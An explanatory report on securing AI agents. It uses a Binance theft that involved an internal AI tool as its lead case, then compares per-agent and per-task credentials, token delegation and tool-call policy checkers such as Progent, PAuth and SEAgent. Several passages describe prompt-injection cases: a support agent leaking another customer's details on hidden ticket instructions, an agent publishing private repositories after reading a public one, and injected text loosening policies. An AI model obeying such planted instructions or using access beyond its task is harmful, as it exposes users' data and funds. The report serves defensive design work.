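Some news coverage overstated AI's role. Constantin opens by saying that the attackers used the AI tool to take control of Binance's wallets, but the tool got them only as far as two engineers' computers. They still needed A's token and a way to make the signing service accept their payments. Landymore (2026), in the headline *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames the practice of having AI write software from plain-language requests. The internal tool may have been a coding assistant, but the steps Binance described involved malicious downloads and a stolen permission, and none depended on faulty AI-written code.

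Nothing reported shows that the tool planned the theft. Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026), an article on a business news site, notes that Binance's report does not establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried out the attack. The people who ran the interviews chose B as a target weeks before anyone misused the tool.

Security executive Ori Segal gives a more careful explanation in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He argues that the victim's AI was the new element and that the attackers needed no AI for the other steps. He also says an overly broad deployment permission was a cause.

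The June break-in supports Segal. The attackers had already taken over A's computer once, without any AI tool. If Binance had been slower to notice, they might have found a deployment permission there and reached the signing service four months earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 employees use an internal AI tool and ten of them hold permissions like A's. With the tool's edge in place, an intruder can start from any of the 1,000 computers. Removing the edge makes the theft much harder, but an intruder who takes over one of the ten employees' computers can still reach the signing service. Preventing the ten permissions from being used to start a program that the signing service trusts would close this route from all 1,000 computers.

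Another exchange, Bitget, lost $387 million in September, and Donnelly wrote that it happened "the same way". He published this on 30 October, before Binance had disclosed the use of its AI tool, so the comparison can only cover the later part of the attack, in which an exchange's own systems sign the thief's payments. The Bitget theft suggests that this part works whether or not an AI tool is involved.

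Segal's point has a limit, because someone has to install and update the wallet software. Binance could restrict which programs a DevOps engineer may deploy, and where, but it couldn't remove the permission from everyone. Granting it only for the length of one deployment, an approach related to the task-scoped credentials proposed for AI agents, would have helped less than it might seem, because the attackers had access to A's computer for up to nine days and could have waited until A next deployed something. As long as a few computers must hold dangerous permissions, it matters a great deal which other computers can command them, and that is where the AI tool did its damage.

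He Yi, Binance's co-chief executive, said in late November that the company had loosened some access during the year's push to adopt AI. If that included deployment permissions, the push contributed to both of the disputed edges. If it covered only what the AI tool could reach, Segal's over-broad permission was a separate and perhaps older problem. Her statement is consistent with either. An executive's admission that her own company relaxed its controls deserves some weight, although a recent lapse is less embarrassing than a years-old weakness. Investigators had not established the final technical cause when she spoke.

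Tyler Reguly of the security firm Fortra emphasized the first step more. He told Muncaster that companies should expect employees to interview for other jobs during working hours, and should control what staff can download and run on company laptops. He conceded that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down without disrupting their work.

Stricter laptop controls would have made the break-in less likely, but Binance's record suggests that trying to prevent break-ins isn't enough. The company said it detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. If those attacks were comparable to this one and only this one succeeded, Binance's defences stopped about 98% of attacks, and the company lost $6.3 billion in the one they missed.

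### Freezing the money and repairing the path

By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, 45% of the total. In its first notice, Binance had put the frozen amount at about $3 billion. The later figure could still change with reconciliation and market prices, and Makhana Mornings cautions that frozen money has not necessarily been returned. Binance promised to cover all customer losses from its own funds and an emergency reserve.

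The frozen share depended on the kind of asset the attackers took. Some digital currencies have an issuer or operator who can block a transfer after the fact, but others, such as bitcoin, do not. Donnelly estimated that the attackers held $3.33 billion in assets that nobody can freeze. The same service could sign away both kinds of asset, but money in assets that can be frozen was less exposed. For a payment system, the harm term $h$ in the blast radius therefore depends partly on whether anyone outside the attacker's reach can undo the payment.

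Binance says it has rebuilt the affected wallet system and the AI tool, including the tool's access controls. It has also replaced the affected computers, retired engineers' credentials and tokens, narrowed staff access and turned to outside auditors. Rebuilding the tool could remove the edge from B's computer to the other two, if the new version lacks the old one's authority over employees' machines. Retiring the tokens cuts the edge from A's computer to the servers only until Binance issues new ones. Binance had already changed A's credentials in June, but A's computer held a powerful token again in October. Narrowing staff access is therefore a more lasting repair than retiring tokens, if it limits what a deployed program can reach as well as who can deploy one.

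Binance also said it had strengthened the risk controls on its wallet service, but the passages Muncaster quotes give no details. This could be the most valuable change, because a limit inside the signing service would apply to anyone who reached it. A simple Ethereum wallet used to make one payment per signature, but since a change to the network in May 2025 a single signature can authorise a batch. Binance listed "an advanced transaction-authorisation method" among the attackers' techniques, which may refer to this. A cap on the number of signatures would do little against a batch, so the service would have to cap the amount of money leaving the wallets. The program that sets the cap would also have to be out of reach of anyone who can deploy a container.

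Two weeks before the theft, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, had recommended that companies give each deployed AI agent its own identity and limited privileges, restrict which network addresses it can contact, and log its consequential actions. If the AI tool had had its own identity, Binance could have seen that the tool, and not A or C, was acting on their computers, and could have shut it off without disabling either engineer's account. Makhana Mornings suggests that companies also run a drill to test whether revoking an account ends access along the whole chain. Revoking B's account after 20 October might have achieved little, since the attackers by then controlled two other engineers' computers.

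## Credentials issued per agent and per task

Binance's AI tool would have been easier to trace and switch off if it had had its own identity, but an identity doesn't limit what an agent can do. Those limits depend on which systems the agent's credentials give it access to, and for how long.

### Four ways to give an agent access

The simplest arrangement is to give an agent all the access of the person it works for. For example, a coding agent on an engineer's laptop can often use any login the engineer has there. If those logins cover 12 systems and the engineer wants help with one, the agent can still reach all 12, and so can anyone who takes control of it.

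This arrangement also makes it hard to find out who did what. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) divides the problem into three parts: noticing that an agent caused an action, proving this to the login service, and recording it in the cloud provider's logs. The first part is fairly easy because popular coding agents identify themselves and their current session to the programs they start. This information helps a company investigate an agent's mistake, but an intruder on the laptop could leave it out, and the logs would then attribute the intruder's actions to the engineer.

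Another common arrangement is a service account that several agents or programs share. *Governing AI Agent Identities* (Borah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that received a token from an existing role during a two-week pilot. Nobody narrowed the token after the pilot ended, so it could still read the entire customer table. A ticket then arrived with hidden instructions to include a different customer's details in the reply, and the agent complied. The case seems to be hypothetical, and Borah works for Akto, which sells security products for agents, but each step is plausible.

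A company can also give each agent its own identity. On 1 December 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced identities for every agent and sub-agent that its customers run. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* cautions that an agent with a broad role can still do everything that role allows, whatever its identity is called. Borah similarly warns that moving an administrator's key into a vault makes the key harder to steal, but an agent that can use the key is as dangerous as before.

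The narrowest arrangement is to issue a credential for each task. The issuer, a service that checks the agent's identity and creates its credentials, might let the agent read one customer's invoices for the next 15 minutes. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends limiting credentials to what each task needs and letting them expire after 15 to 60 minutes. NIST, the US standards agency, set out a similar rule for people and programs in *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020). Each grant of access covers one session with the least privilege the task needs, and access to one resource does not automatically bring access to another.

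| Arrangement | What an intruder in the agent can use | What the company can trace and switch off |
|---|---|---|
| The user's full access | Everything the user can reach | The agent's actions look like the user's, and blocking the account blocks both |
| Shared service account | Everything that any program on the account needs | The programs look alike, and blocking the account stops them all |
| Identity per agent | Everything the agent needs for any of its tasks | One agent |
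| Credential per task | What the current task needs, until the credential expires | One task |

Borah argues that if the support agent's token had been limited to "a single lookup", the data leak would have been only an anomaly in the logs. That is true only if the token is tied to the customer who wrote the ticket. Over a week, a support agent may need to look up any customer, so even a narrowly scoped identity for the agent would have allowed the attack. A credential issued for that ticket and valid only for that customer's record would have blocked it.

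### Twelve systems and 90 days

One way to compare these arrangements is to multiply the number of systems a credential opens by the hours it stays valid. Suppose a company has 12 systems and replaces its credentials every 90 days, or 2,160 hours.

| Credential | Systems | Hours valid | System-hours exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all agents | 12 | 2,160 | 25,920 |
| One agent's own | 3 | 2,160 | 6,480 |
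| One task's | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These figures assume that a thief copies the credential as soon as the company issues it. A thief who copies it at a random moment gets half as much on average.

Giving the agent its own credential removes three quarters of the exposure. Replacing it with a task credential removes nearly all the rest, mostly because a task credential expires sooner. A one-hour credential for all 12 systems would expose 12 system-hours, while a 90-day credential for a single system would expose 2,160.

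The measure overstates the benefit of expiry because it counts every hour of access as equally harmful. A one-hour credential for Binance's signing service would have lasted long enough for most of the theft. Expiry does more against a spy who wants to read new email for months, while the number of systems a credential can reach and the actions it permits matter more when an attacker wants to erase data or move money.

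Expiry helps less when the company detects thefts quickly. If it reliably finds and revokes a stolen credential within three days, the shared credential exposes at most 12 × 72 = 864 system-hours. The one-hour credential expires even if nobody notices the theft. Borah therefore recommends that credentials expire in less time than the company needs to detect misuse, and that companies measure how long a compromised credential stays useful. Borah considers this measure more informative than the share of agents listed in an inventory, because a company can list every agent and still take weeks to revoke a credential.

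The credentials in Amazon's December preview expire fairly quickly. 林 (2026), in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*, reports that signed tokens last at most one hour. Certificates, which prove a program's identity in a different format, last 12 hours by default, and an administrator can shorten that to one hour. If an agent's certificate opened three systems, the default would expose each for 12 hours, or 36 system-hours in total. As with the tokens stolen from Drift, a short lifetime doesn't help if the thief can also renew the credential.

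The count of systems can also understate an intruder's reach, because one system may contain credentials for others. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from the AI model and dataset host Hugging Face, describes an intrusion that July in which the intruder extended their access using credentials found along the way.

### From user to agent to sub-agent to tool

Agents often pass work to other agents, and each needs some authority to do its part. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes five levels: the user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tools. Authority starts with the user and should only narrow as it passes down. The organisation can also forbid things that the user asks for.

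OAuth token exchange, an internet standard from 2020, is one way to arrange this. Suppose Maya, an account manager with access to 12 systems, asks an agent whether customer 4417 has paid:

1. Maya logs in. The login server issues a token that lets the agent's application act for her within a stated scope.
2. The agent sends this token back to the login server with proof of its own identity. It asks for a new token that works only at the billing system and only for reading. The server checks its rules and issues a token that names Maya as the user and the agent as the one acting for her.
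3. The agent gives the search to a sub-agent, which exchanges the token again for one that covers only customer 4417. The new token names the sub-agent as the current actor and can list the agent as an earlier one.
4. The billing system checks the token's signature, expiry date, intended destination and scope. It also checks whether Maya herself may see this customer, and then returns the record.

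If $U$ is what Maya may do, $A$ what the company allows the agent to do and $T$ what the task needs, the final token should allow only what all three have in common:

$$P = U \cap A \cap T$$

Maya can access 12 systems and the agent can access three, but the task needs only one record in one of them. The same rule would stop the shared healthcare agent described earlier from giving patient records to a colleague who lacks access to them. It also means that requests to the billing system carry the requester's own authority, unlike the requests to Hardy's compiler.

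AWS assigns broad limits to the role the agent's process runs under, limits for one operation to the credentials for that call, and limits that depend on the user to the service that receives the request. It also recommends a fixed ceiling on each agent's role, which holds even if someone later loosens the agent's ordinary permissions. Without that ceiling, an agent that can edit access policies could raise its own privileges. In its public description of its new identities, Amazon promises an agent "no more access than the person it's working for". That maximum is useful, but it would still allow Maya's agent access to 12 systems.

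The token exchange standard doesn't require a new token to be narrower than the old one, so whether it is narrower depends on the login server's rules. The standard also allows the new token to name only the user, in which case the billing system can't tell that an agent was involved. Even when a token lists the earlier agents in the chain, the standard tells services not to base access decisions on them. A company that wants to keep payroll data away from any chain involving an outside supplier's agent would therefore have to enforce that rule at the login server.

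Surapani and colleagues point out that delegation can also branch and merge rather than follow a single chain. A sub-agent might receive one token for reading a customer's contract and another, from a different agent, for sending email. Each token is narrow, but together they let the sub-agent send the contract to a stranger. In their review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues name limiting such combined effects as one of the two main unsolved problems.

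### Macaroons

Token exchange requires a request to the login server every time an agent passes on a task. Macaroons, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues at Google described in 2014, are credentials that the holder can narrow without contacting a server. Nobody who receives the narrower version can widen it.

The design uses HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Without the key, nobody can feasibly compute the code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. A service with a secret key $K$ creates a macaroon with the identifier $\text{id}$. Each restriction $c_i$ that someone adds produces a new code, with the previous code as its key:

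$$s_0 = \text{HMAC}(K, \text{id}), \qquad s_i = \text{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i)$$

Say Maya's agent holds a macaroon with the restriction $c_1$, "read only", and the code $s_1$. Before it hands the search to a sub-agent, it adds $c_2$, "customer 4417 only", and computes $s_2$. It then passes on the identifier, both restrictions and $s_2$, but not $s_1$. The sub-agent can add a third restriction, such as an expiry time, but it can't remove the second, because that would require $s_1$. When the billing system receives the macaroon, it recomputes the codes in order, starting from $K$, and compares the last one with the code it received. It then checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

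Because the arithmetic prevents widening, a badly configured login server can't undo the narrowing. But the narrowing restricts only whoever receives the narrower macaroon. An intruder in the main agent still has $s_1$, and anyone who steals $K$ can create macaroons for everything the service offers. The agent also has to choose the right restriction, and may choose a loose one if injected text has misled it. Finally, every service must understand the restrictions, but most business software accepts OAuth tokens and not macaroons.

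Neither method controls what a sub-agent writes in its report. Surapani and colleagues recommend tracking where text came from separately from how authority was delegated, and checking both when an agent calls a tool.

### An intruder inside the running agent

The figure of one system-hour applies only if a thief copies the credential and leaves. An intruder who controls the running agent can request another credential when the first one expires. The issuer sees a request that comes from the right agent and may describe a plausible task. Someone who can only inject text into what the agent reads may not need to obtain the credentials, because the agent will request and use them itself.

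Suppose the issuer lets the agent use up to $k$ systems at a time, and the company takes $D$ hours to discover the intruder. The exposure is then up to

$$k \times D$$

system-hours, however short-lived each credential is. If the agent may use all 12 systems at once and nobody notices for 90 days, the total is again 25,920. With three systems and three days it is 216. Even with a limit of one system at a time, an intruder could visit all 12 in 12 hours unless the issuer also restricts which systems the agent may ever request.

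Short-lived credentials still help in this case. The intruder has to remain inside the agent and keep requesting new credentials, which gives the company a record to examine and one place to cut off access. Once the company disables the agent's identity, the last one-hour credential expires within an hour.

Research on AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents, shows why the permissions behind a temporary credential matter. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in September on work by BeyondTrust, which sells products for controlling privileged access. The researchers found two flaws in a software kit that developers use with AgentCore. Either could let hostile input run commands in the sandbox, an isolated environment where agents execute code. From inside the sandbox, the researchers read the temporary credentials of the role attached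 to it.

The sandbox's isolation held, but the intruder didn't need to break it because the role's credentials were already inside and worked elsewhere in the customer's cloud account. There were no credentials to take if the customer had attached no role, but if the role had excessive permissions, an intruder could reach other Amazon services, and the activity could look legitimate in the logs. Amazon gave both flaws the same severity score, 7.3 out of 10 on one common scale, but the blast radius could differ greatly between customers, depending on the role.

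Amazon fixed the first flaw, but BeyondTrust then found a way around the fix. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), a security notice from 23 July, two months before BeyondTrust published its research, announced that version 1.18.1 of the kit fixed the second flaw. AWS told customers who couldn't upgrade to keep untrusted or model-generated input away from the affected function. Treating model output as untrusted is sensible, since a stranger may have influenced it. BeyondTrust's advice dealt more with the blast radius. It recommended attaching no role to code that doesn't need one and giving other roles narrow permissions. Mascellino mentions no attack that used the flaws.

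Default permissions can be too broad. Amazon's starter toolkit for AgentCore can create an agent's role automatically, but Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, warned that the default role was risky and gave access to other agents' memory. A company could use the toolkit to give every agent its own identity and still leave the agents able to access one another's memory.

### The issuer as a hub

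Issuing credentials for each task also creates a new hub, the service that issues them. Suppose a company has 200 agents, each allowed to use three of its 12 systems. An intruder in one agent can reach three systems, while an intruder who controls the issuer can reach all 12 in the name of any agent. Short expiry times give no protection against the second intruder, who can keep issuing new credentials, as the attackers in the SolarWinds campaign could with stolen login-signing keys.

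Amazon's identity service for AgentCore shows how much authority collects in such a service. It keeps agents in a central directory and helps them reach outside services such as GitHub, Salesforce and Slack, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon releases identity and access management service for agentic AI* (2025). AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* report that in November 2026 Amazon expanded a built-in role's permission to obtain agents' access tokens so that it covers all resources. Any mistake in how the service uses this role could therefore affect more agents, but the change isn't evidence of a vulnerability, because Amazon reserves this kind of role for its own service.

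The same concentration can occur at a gateway, a single service through which agents reach many tools. Each AgentCore gateway runs under one role, which needs every permission its tools require. If ten tools each need a different database, the gateway's role can open all ten. AWS recommends setting separate login rules for each tool and passing the user's identity through the gateway, so that the service at the other end can refuse what the user isn't allowed to do. This protects well against a user who tries to exploit the gateway as a confused deputy, but less well against an intruder who controls the gateway. The intruder can wait for a user with broad access, or use the gateway's own role at any service that doesn't check the user.

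An issuer is still usually easier to defend than 200 agents, because it can be a small program with one job and doesn't need to read email or web pages. The agents shouldn't be able to change its rules, and a signing key that the issuer can use but not export would limit what an intruder could steal. But every agent depends on the issuer. If each credential lasts an hour and the issuer breaks down, all the agents lose access within an hour.

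### Can anyone list an agent's needs in advance?

Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Much of the evidence fits this view. The support agent's token was too broad because nobody had narrowed an old role, and the AgentCore flaws were most dangerous where a customer had granted too much access. Companies made both mistakes with ordinary software long before they had agents. If Cosgrove is right, companies mostly need to apply least privilege more carefully.

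Borah disagrees about how far the old methods apply to agents. A conventional service account does a narrow, predictable job, so a person can decide its permissions once. An agent works out its own steps, so the permissions it needs are determined only while it runs.

AWS recommends starting with no permissions, adding what each task needs, and using logs of past activity to suggest a narrower policy. Logs are a good guide for an agent that does similar work every day, but they don't include legitimate tasks that haven't come up yet. If the agent has already been reading things it shouldn't, the suggested policy may preserve that access. A policy that is too strict causes errors, and AWS warns against responding to each one by adding permissions that nobody later removes.

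The number of agents makes the old methods harder to apply. Borah says accounts for programs already outnumber those for people by more than 50 to 1 in many companies. At that ratio, a company with 2,000 employees would have over 100,000 program accounts. AWS recommends reviewing permissions every quarter. At one minute per account, each review would take nearly 1,700 hours, or about ten people working full-time for a month. Software can do much of the checking, but it can't always determine why an agent has a permission or whether anyone still needs the agent. Credentials that expire unless someone renews them reduce this work, because a forgotten agent eventually loses access.

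Cosgrove and Borah are each right about a different limit. A company can usually set the outer limit of an agent's access in advance. It knows that a support agent will never need payroll, and an ordinary review could reduce the agent's access from 12 systems to three. But nobody can know in advance which customer's record the agent will need for a given task, so only a process that runs at the time of the task can narrow access further.

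The protection a per-task credential gives depends on who decides its scope. If the agent describes its own task to the issuer, a hostile email can influence that description, and the agent may request exactly the access the attacker wants. A safer issuer would set the limits from records that the email can't change. For a support ticket, it could limit access to the account of the customer who opened the ticket, as recorded by the ticketing system. Invoices and code repositories also have records that could supply such limits.

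That approach works badly for an open-ended request such as "find out why sales fell in March", for which the agent could reasonably need several databases. The company could let the agent read widely but not write or contact anyone outside, or it could have a person confirm each new system. Even a well-chosen credential doesn't ensure that each use of it makes sense. An agent with permission to pay suppliers could try to pay the wrong one, and preventing that requires a check on the individual tool call.

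## Progent and similar systems: checking each tool call against a policy

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier, Acme, $900 and holds a token that lets it make transfers. The payment system will accept the token for a transfer of any size to anyone. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang et al., 2026) traces this to the design of OAuth, whose scopes cover a type of action but not its arguments, such as the amount and the recipient.

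Finer scopes would help only a little. With a scope for transfers up to $1,000, an agent asked to pay Acme $900 could still pay a stranger $1,000. A separate scope for every payee and amount would be unmanageable, and nobody can write a scope in advance for an amount such as "a quarter of my balance".

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which are common software for building agents. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default they don't check whether each call, with its particular arguments, is authorised.

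### Where a designer can narrow authority

A designer can narrow an agent's authority at five levels.

| Level | What the designer decides | Example for the Acme payment |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Which tools the agent can see | Show the payment tool and hide the tool that adds new payees |
| The call | Whether the agent may use a tool now | Allow a payment only after the agent has retrieved an approved invoice |
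| Arguments | Which values the call may contain | Allow only Acme as payee and at most $900 |
| Returned data | How much of the result the agent receives | Return Acme's invoice and not the whole ledger |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | Let the sub-agent read the invoice but not pay it |

Hiding the payment tool from an agent doesn't help once the agent needs to make a payment, and checking who gets paid doesn't stop the agent from reading the whole ledger.

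### Progent's rules

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a checking program between an agent and its tools. Progent works mainly on calls and their arguments. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and sets conditions on the arguments. Here are two invented rules in plain notation:

```
allow   send_payment   when payee = "Acme" and amount <= 900
forbid  send_payment   when amount > 5000;  fallback: ask the user
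```

When the agent tries to call a tool, Progent proceeds as follows:

1. It collects the rules for that tool and checks the "forbid" rules first. If one applies, Progent blocks the call and carries out the rule's fallback, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message.
2. It then checks the "allow" rules. If one applies, the call goes ahead unchanged.
3. If no rule applies, Progent blocks the call.

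The system therefore lets a $900 payment to Acme go ahead, blocks a $900 payment to a stranger because no rule allows it, and asks the user to decide on a $6,000 payment. By default, the error message includes the reason for the refusal and an instruction to continue with the user's task, so the agent can keep working after an injection is blocked.

No language model takes part in this check, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same answer. An attacker who rewords a malicious email 100 times may eventually fool the agent, but the payment to the stranger will fail every time unless the policy changes.

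A company can write fixed rules that apply to every task. A model writes the remaining rules for each task from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. The request often doesn't contain enough information for a complete policy. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. But the to-do list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, which requires tools the policy doesn't allow.

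A model proposes the change, and an SMT solver, a program that tests logical conditions, compares the two policies. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that the current policy $P$ allows, Progent applies a new policy $P'$ automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

An update that would allow even one new call is an expansion and needs approval. Adding the Slack tool is an expansion, while restricting Slack messages to the user's own account is a narrowing. If a malicious email leads the model to propose adding a tool for sending mail, the solver flags this as an expansion too.

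The solver prevents permissions from growing unnoticed, but it can't check whether a narrowing is correct. Suppose the approved policy lets the agent message anyone on Slack, and injected text presents the attacker's account as the user's. Restricting messages to that account is a narrowing, so Progent would apply it without approval. The attacker gains nothing that the policy didn't already allow; the mistake was approving messages to anyone.

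### Progent's test results

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks using data that contains hidden instructions meant to hijack them. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, both ran the agent and wrote the policies. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

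The AgentDojo result depended on how Progent handled policy updates:

| Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| First policy stays fixed | 2.5% |
| Every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Every expansion refused | Slightly below 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The headline figure of 1.0% comes from the setting that approves everything, which Shi and colleagues chose as a worst case. The solver's warnings therefore stopped nothing in that test, and the result mostly measures how well a model writes policies. The 0% figure depends on a careful reviewer who never approves unrestricted transfers or adds an attacker's address. Reviewers may be that careful if they get few requests, and only 6% of updates were expansions.

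Newer models are less vulnerable without Progent but still benefit from it. Against Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it. Shi and colleagues also tried injecting text aimed at the model that updates the policy, such as an instruction to allow all tools. This raised the attack success rate only slightly, even with automatic approval.

Progent's evaluation left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, because they use only calls the task needs. That is fair in a test of permissions, but such attacks can still leave the user with the wrong hotel. Progent also doesn't cover false statements in the agent's answers. Most of its failures on ASB involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

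Sources disagree somewhat about how much Progent reduces task completion. In *AgenTRIM*, Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026) compared published AgentDojo results and found that agents completed clearly fewer tasks with Progent, but they may have used Progent's results from an earlier version of the system.

### Three newer designs

PAuth, proposed by Sharma and colleagues, can stop a thief who takes the agent's token and contacts the payment system directly, which Progent can't do, because in PAuth each service does its own checking. The user's signed request goes to every service involved, where a model works out which calls to expect. If the user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account, Chase expects one payment to Citi, for a quarter of the balance Citi reports. Citi signs the balance so that the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a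 payment of $100 but not $101. To get around this, an intruder would need to submit requests as the user. The drawbacks are that every service needs a model and sees the whole request, so a bank may learn what the user is buying.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a system that checks the path information has taken. It uses mandatory access control, in which every program must follow central rules that no program can change. A developer labels each tool, agent and database, for instance as a source of unfiltered outside content or as a highly sensitive action. SEAgent records the flow of information between them as a graph. One rule blocks sensitive changes that follow a read of unfiltered outside content.

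SEAgent also catches confused deputies, because a path can run through several agents. In one test case, an untrusted web-browsing agent sent a message to a trusted smart-lock agent, which then tried to unlock a door. SEAgent blocked the call because the path began with the untrusted agent, though a check on the smart-lock agent's own permissions would have allowed it. Unlike Progent, however, SEAgent defaults to allowing any call that no rule covers, so a missing rule or a wrong label can let a harmful call through.

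*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes risk-aware causal gating, which hides a dangerous tool until the task needs it and a trusted step has established that the agent may use it. The agent can't call a hidden tool, even if an injection has fooled it. But the method doesn't check the arguments of a call. In one test task, the agent has to read an email from Dana and send a reply. The sending tool appears after the agent has read the email, which could contain an instruction to change the recipient.

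| System | Attacks | Legitimate work affected | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAuth | Blocked all 634 altered calls | 29 of 100 tasks needed the user's help in their original wording, and none after rewording | $0.002 to $0.038 per task at each service |
| SEAgent | Success on AgentDojo fell from 39.14% to 0% | Wrongly flagged 0% to 5.13% of tasks, depending on how many tools they used | About 3 to 6 milliseconds for policy checks |
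| Risk-aware causal gating | Dangerous calls under injection fell from 25% to 0% of trials | None at the recommended setting, but half of the tasks that needed a dangerous tool failed at a poor one | About 17% more text for the model to process |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems. Sharma and colleagues altered tool calls directly instead of trying to fool a model. Iyer and Babu's 25% reflects their benchmark, in which 20 of the 80 tasks made a dangerous tool visible too early under the simpler filter they used for comparison. All seven models called the tool in each of those tasks, but the test setup generally forced them to choose from a very short list, so this is weak evidence of how easily the models are fooled.

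SEAgent's low false-alarm rate may not carry over to office work. Ji and colleagues used AgentDojo to measure attacks but a different benchmark, API-Bank, to measure false alarms. If a developer labels incoming email as unfiltered, the rule against sensitive changes would also stop an agent from paying a bill that arrived by email, even if the user had asked it to.

### Excess authority in tool servers

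Many agents connect to their tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server offers an agent the tools of a particular service, such as GitHub. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions. They also cite research showing that MCP servers frequently run with broad access to their host computer.

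*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) uses GitHub's server as an example. If a user connects it with an older, broad type of token, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and can use them in every repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. If the user has 30 repositories, the agent has up to 1,200 combinations of tool and repository, but needs only two of them for this task.

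Attackers can use permissions that an agent doesn't need for its current task. In one reported case, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish the contents. A token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented this. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access that this token wouldn't provide.

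The problem extends beyond GitHub. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) identified six real connectors between AI assistants and other services that had more permissions than they needed. In tests cited by Parkinson and colleagues, 6 of 11 agents picked an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of 544 scenarios, although a weaker one would have worked. The same paper cites an analysis that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are ordinary automated scripts, were over-privileged.

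AgenTRIM is designed to remove the most dangerous part of the surplus. When the agent's next step includes any reading, AgenTRIM shows it all the read-only tools and no others. When every call in the step would change something, AgenTRIM shows only the tools for those calls, and a second model judges each call. On AgentDojo, agents used only about a quarter of the tools available to them but every high-risk tool that AgenTRIM revealed, so the unused authority was mostly authority to read, which can still expose private data. The second model receives only a summary of the task's progress, but injected text might still reach it because the summary draws on what the tools returned.

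### Policies that are too broad or too narrow

These systems are weakest at deciding which permissions a task needs. Zhu and colleagues asked models to choose the smallest set of permissions for a range of requests. Commercial models got it right 70% to 83% of the time, and open models 20% to 34%. Their system, MiniScope, instead arranges a service's OAuth scopes in a hierarchy and calculates the smallest set that covers the agent's plan. This adds 1% to 7% to the running time. But a hijacked agent can submit a plan that needs more permissions, and the user then has to refuse it. MiniScope also can't distinguish a payment to Acme from one to a stranger if both fall within the same scope.

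Sometimes no single set of permissions is the smallest. An agent looking for an invoice might manage with read access to either the user's mail or the company's shared files, and neither includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope settles such choices with a cost model and doesn't discuss whether the best answer is unique. Reviewers for another benchmark, ToolPrivBench, discarded cases where it was unclear which tool had less privilege. Scores such as 70% to 83% therefore depend partly on how the researchers defined "smallest".

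A policy can also be too narrow because the user left something out. In one of the original AgentDojo tasks, the user asks the agent to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels" on Slack. PAuth can't work out which channels to allow, so it asks the user. In the reworded version, the request names the channels and PAuth doesn't have to ask. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent do this rewording before it submits the request, and they assume that the user reads the result carefully. If the agent has copied an attacker's account number into the request and the user doesn't notice, every service will allow the payment to the attacker because it matches the request.

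Asking the user more often has its own drawbacks. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope required confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the type of user. Someone who makes 20 requests a day would face about four to 12 interruptions. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts may have been for legitimate actions, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but people who nearly always approve may stop reading the prompts.

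*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could lead Progent to relax its own policy. The solver now flags any such change, so the danger is that an approver will accept it. CapScope, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), sets an upper limit on permissions for the whole task before the agent sees any repository text or tool output. Sub-agents receive grants derived from that limit. Injected text can't influence the limit, but neither can useful information the agent finds later, so an initial limit that is too strict may block legitimate work.

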